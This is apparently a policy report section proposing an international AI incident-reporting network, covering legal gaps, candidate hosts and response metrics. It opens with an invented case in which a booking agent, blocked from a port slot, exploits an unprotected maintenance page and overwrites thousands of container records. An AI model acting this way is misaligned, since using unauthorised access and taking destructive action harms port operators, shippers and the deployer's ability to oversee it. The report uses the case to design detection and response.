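An invented incident shows how the parts would work together. A provider in country A sells a hosted model, and a freight company in country B has built a booking agent on it. One Friday at 18:00 UTC, the agent can't get a slot at a port in country C. It finds an unprotected maintenance page and, while trying to make room for its shipment, overwrites the location records of thousands of containers. All three countries belong to the network.

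| Hours after the damage | What country C knows | What the firm in B knows | What the provider in A knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Its dashboard shows a successful booking | Nothing; the traffic looks normal |
| 2 | Containers aren't where the records say. The port stops its cranes and suspects criminals | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 | The requests came from a cloud service in B, and their pattern suggests an AI agent | Nothing | Nothing |
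| 6 | It sends the first notice to B and the secretariat, which copies it to all members | Nothing | A's contact point has the notice, but it names no model |
| 9 | The source is a freight company, not a hostile government | B's contact point has traced it through the cloud service. It stops the agent and saves the logs | Nothing |
| 12 | Which maintenance page the agent used; the port closes it | What the agent did, but not why | Which customer and which minutes to look at; it saves its own logs |
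| 24 | The port has restored its records from a backup | Its instructions told the agent never to stop without a confirmed booking | Two other customers' agents, in countries D and E, have tried similar things |
| 30 | Every member receives an alert with a temporary safeguard | The same | The same |
| 72 | It receives a fuller report and can check it against the port's logs | It has changed its instructions | It is testing a fix |

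The notice at hour 6 could fit on one page:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case number | C-014, for everyone to repeat in later messages |
| What happened | Someone changed a port's container records; cranes have stopped |
| Start | 18:00 UTC, estimated from logs |
| Still happening | Unknown |
| AI involvement | Suspected: the requests came within seconds of each other and changed after each failure |
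| Model and operator | Unknown |
| Source | Cloud addresses in B, with exact times |
| Who else may be at risk | Ports that use the same terminal software |
| Request | B: find the customer and save its logs. Others: search for the same addresses |
| Who may read it | Contact points and port operators |
| Call back | Name and number of the duty officer |

Half of the notice is uncertain and it doesn't mention a cause, but it gives B enough information to find the agent and other ports enough to check their systems. The fuller report would add the model version, the firm's instructions, the tools the agent could use and the root cause.

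Later updates would need to show clearly how far the incident has been resolved. Gomez and colleagues use four steps to judge whether harm is reversible: containing the incident, regaining control, restoring the technical systems and restoring society to its earlier state. In the port case, the first step would be complete at hour 9, when the firm stops the agent, and the third at hour 24. If medicines had spoiled in a stranded container, the fourth might take weeks. Recording a separate date for each step would avoid confusion over what a single "end date" means.

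These times are optimistic because they assume that duty officers answer on a Friday night, the cloud company cooperates and the port has a recent backup. The port also noticed within two hours because its containers weren't where the records said. If the agent had copied a customer list instead, C might never have noticed, just as Australia had not noticed the Medicare breach before OpenAI wrote. The best hope would then be that an alert about a similar case elsewhere led the provider to search its logs.

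### Where the warning would stall today

Suppose A is the United States, B is Germany and C is Kenya. At hour 6, Kenyan officials would have no list of AI contact points. Their cybersecurity agency could contact its German counterpart. This is probably the best route available now, and the Paris call recommends building on such arrangements. If the two agencies worked well together, the firm might still stop its agent that weekend.

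After that, the information would probably go no further. The EU's duty to report on general-purpose models falls on the provider, not on the German firm. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk AI system or puts its own name on one, but a booking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. The firm could switch off its agent without telling the American provider, and the agents in D and E would keep running.

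If the provider did find out, California's law would not clearly require a report, because nobody died or was injured. The EU's definition includes disruption of critical infrastructure, but only if it is "serious and irreversible", and the port was working again within a day. The provider might still have to report a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, within five days of learning that its model was involved. That report would go to officials in Brussels, who have no established process for passing it to officials in Nairobi.

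The port might also struggle to find anyone to hold responsible. The main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta argue that this leaves no clear culprit when an AI system acts by itself. The Paris signatories recognised that laws need to settle who is responsible when large-scale harm crosses a border. Until the law does so, the firm's lawyers would have good reason to advise saying little.

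In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the problem of disclosure and offered to help Australia develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to AI incidents. An agreement with Australia alone would not help other countries.

### How AI differs from drugs, products and outbreaks

AI models change much faster than medicines or consumer products, sometimes within weeks, which makes shared reports less useful and leaves less time to share them. Providers would have to keep old versions available to investigators. Alerts would also need an expiry date, because otherwise hospitals would keep guarding against faults that the provider had fixed.

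One AI provider may serve customers in a hundred countries. This mostly makes sharing easier, because there are few large developers to contact and one call can reach the company able to fix a hosted model. But the network then depends heavily on a few companies and their home governments. If the United States told its developers not to cooperate, no other member could supply the information they hold.

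An AI provider that receives an alert can also search its past logs for the same behaviour, if it has kept them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through billions of test and training runs. Health services can't re-examine every patient they have treated, so this ability to search past records is perhaps the strongest reason to expect an AI network to achieve things the older networks can't.

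Tracing a cause is harder. A laboratory can identify a virus from a patient's sample without help from the country where the outbreak began, but the port's logs would show only what the agent did, not which model it ran on. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, distinguishes four parties who may shape what a model does: the developer, the organisation that deploys it, the user, and anyone who retrains it or builds software around it. Any of them may be at fault, and a deployer can lie about which model it runs. Countries will have to share reports before they know whom to blame, and companies will resist this.

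Misuse is often deliberate, which makes sharing even harder. Criminals, unlike viruses, can react to published warnings. If they learn which addresses the network is looking for, they will switch to others. The attacker may also be a government. In the port case, C sent its first notice to B, where the agent was running. If B's intelligence service had been behind the attack, it would have learned from the notice what C had found. The International Health Regulations offer no good solution, because they are based on the assumption that a government may hide an outbreak but did not start it. An AI network would need to let a country withhold a notice from another member.

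Technical controls on providers won't solve this. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models while people use them. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second rater agreed on five of seven randomly sampled methods.

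Finally, some AI findings are dangerous to publish, which is rarely true of a drug's side effects, so someone has to decide what to remove before a report goes out. That takes time and gives companies an excuse to remove too much. The network could reduce the delay by sending the safe details first. For example, ports can close a maintenance page without knowing what the agent typed into it.

### Who could host it

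None of the likely hosts has everything the network needs.

| Host | Membership | Technical skill | Trust | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies, including the United States; not China or Kenya | Strong on definitions and data; does not investigate models | High among members, lower among countries that had no say in its rules | Runs a public incident monitor and a common reporting framework; no confidential exchange of incident reports |
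| Network of national AI institutes | Founding members in 2024 included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya; not China | The highest of the four | Good with developers, since the institutes cannot fine them | Works on testing and measurement, not incident alerts |
| UN body | Open to nearly every country | Little of its own so far | Broad legitimacy, but exposed to rivalry between the United States and China | Leaders have asked UN members to explore an institution; none exists |
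| Small group of states | Whoever joins | Depends on the members | High inside the group, uncertain outside it | Paris call signed; Finland and Norway plan expert talks without a timetable |

The OECD is the obvious organization to host the common format. It also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which AI developers voluntarily describe how they manage risks. Its blog post *Inside AI risk management* begins a series on the submissions to the framework's second version. Those submissions give the OECD a working relationship with developers, but occasionally describing a safety process is very different from responding to urgent incidents at any hour.

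The institutes have engineers who could do the analysis. The Future Society would like them to work with standards bodies on incident reports that different countries' systems can read. But the institutes could lose their early access to models if they publicly challenged governments and companies, just as they could if they had enforcement powers, so it would be safer to give the secretariat's job to another organization.

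A UN body is the only host that would include nearly every country, and the UN's AI advisory group called for a global incident reporting system in 2023. Governments discussed AI at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 (Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention*). But the political obstacle is a widening divide between the US and China (Brookings (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Their September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*). A direct line between the two governments may be all that is possible for now.

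A small group of governments, such as the signatories of the Paris call, could start soonest. The Dutch government's text of the call lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Other accounts give six. Britain, Canada, France and Japan were also founding members of the institutes' network, so they could lend analysts to the group. The group could adopt the OECD's format instead of writing its own.

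The group's obvious weakness is that it does not include the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed the Paris call, which covers sharing between companies and governments as well as between governments. The group could ask these companies for contact points without waiting for the US government. Google and Meta did not sign, and the US government could still object to what the three signatory companies share.

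Starting with a limited group of countries looks like the best approach, provided that others can join later and receive urgent alerts in the meantime. An incident can start in any country, and a port in a non-member country needs the warning as much as a port in a member country such as Norway.

### Measuring whether it works

The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks needs few changes to work for AI. The table adds a measure of how quickly someone reads the notice, because that was a problem in Australia.

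| Measure | Calculation | Possible target | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Discovery minus start of the event | 7 days | Up to 54 days |
| First notice | First notice to the affected country minus discovery | 1 day | At least 29 days |
| Receipt | First reading by an official minus arrival | 1 hour | Almost 36 hours |
| Early response | Completion of the first steps minus first notice | 7 days | At least 9 days, if the first steps include telling the key national offices |

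An AI incident network would need to define the first steps in responding to an incident, such as stopping the system, saving the logs and informing the responsible national offices. It would also have to decide how to count a recurring fault. Giving each root cause one case number, and counting victims separately, would keep a single bad update from inflating the incident count.

For each measure, the secretariat would publish the median and the share of cases that met the target. It would have to delay the figures on discovery, because incidents found late would change them. Suppose ten incidents start in November. People find four by December, each within a week, and the other six the next summer. The share that met the target would fall from 100 per cent in December to 40 per cent by autumn. Counting only incidents that started at least a year earlier would be fairer, though that figure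 would also change as people found more.

Follow-up needs two figures, because a country that doesn't use a system has no reason to act:

Reply rate = countries that reported what they found ÷ countries that received the alert

Action rate = countries that acted ÷ countries that found the problem

If 30 countries receive an alert, 24 reply, 12 find the problem and 9 act, the reply rate is 80 per cent and the action rate is 75 per cent of the countries that found the problem. Readers can't calculate either rate from Safety Gate's published total of follow-up actions. The secretariat should also publish the share of alerts that led at least one recipient to find the problem at home. If that share fell very low, the list of events would probably be too broad.

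Underreporting is the hardest to measure, because it requires an independent count. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The network could do the same with two lists of incidents, its own and one that researchers compile from other sources:

Estimated total = incidents on the first list × incidents on the second ÷ incidents on both

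With 40 incidents on the network's list, 30 on the researchers' list and 12 on both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. The network would have received 40 per cent of them, an underreporting rate of 60 per cent. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Famous incidents tend to appear on both, so the true total would probably be above 100 and the underreporting rate above 60 per cent. Good coverage is possible, though. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, which take reports from many kinds of staff.

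Some of these measures could discourage companies from looking for past incidents, which the network needs them to do. When OpenAI searched its old runs, it found a breach that was almost two months old. A discovery score would have counted that against it, and a company that never searched would have looked better. The secretariat should therefore separately report incidents found by searching old records, and publish the share of records each company has searched.
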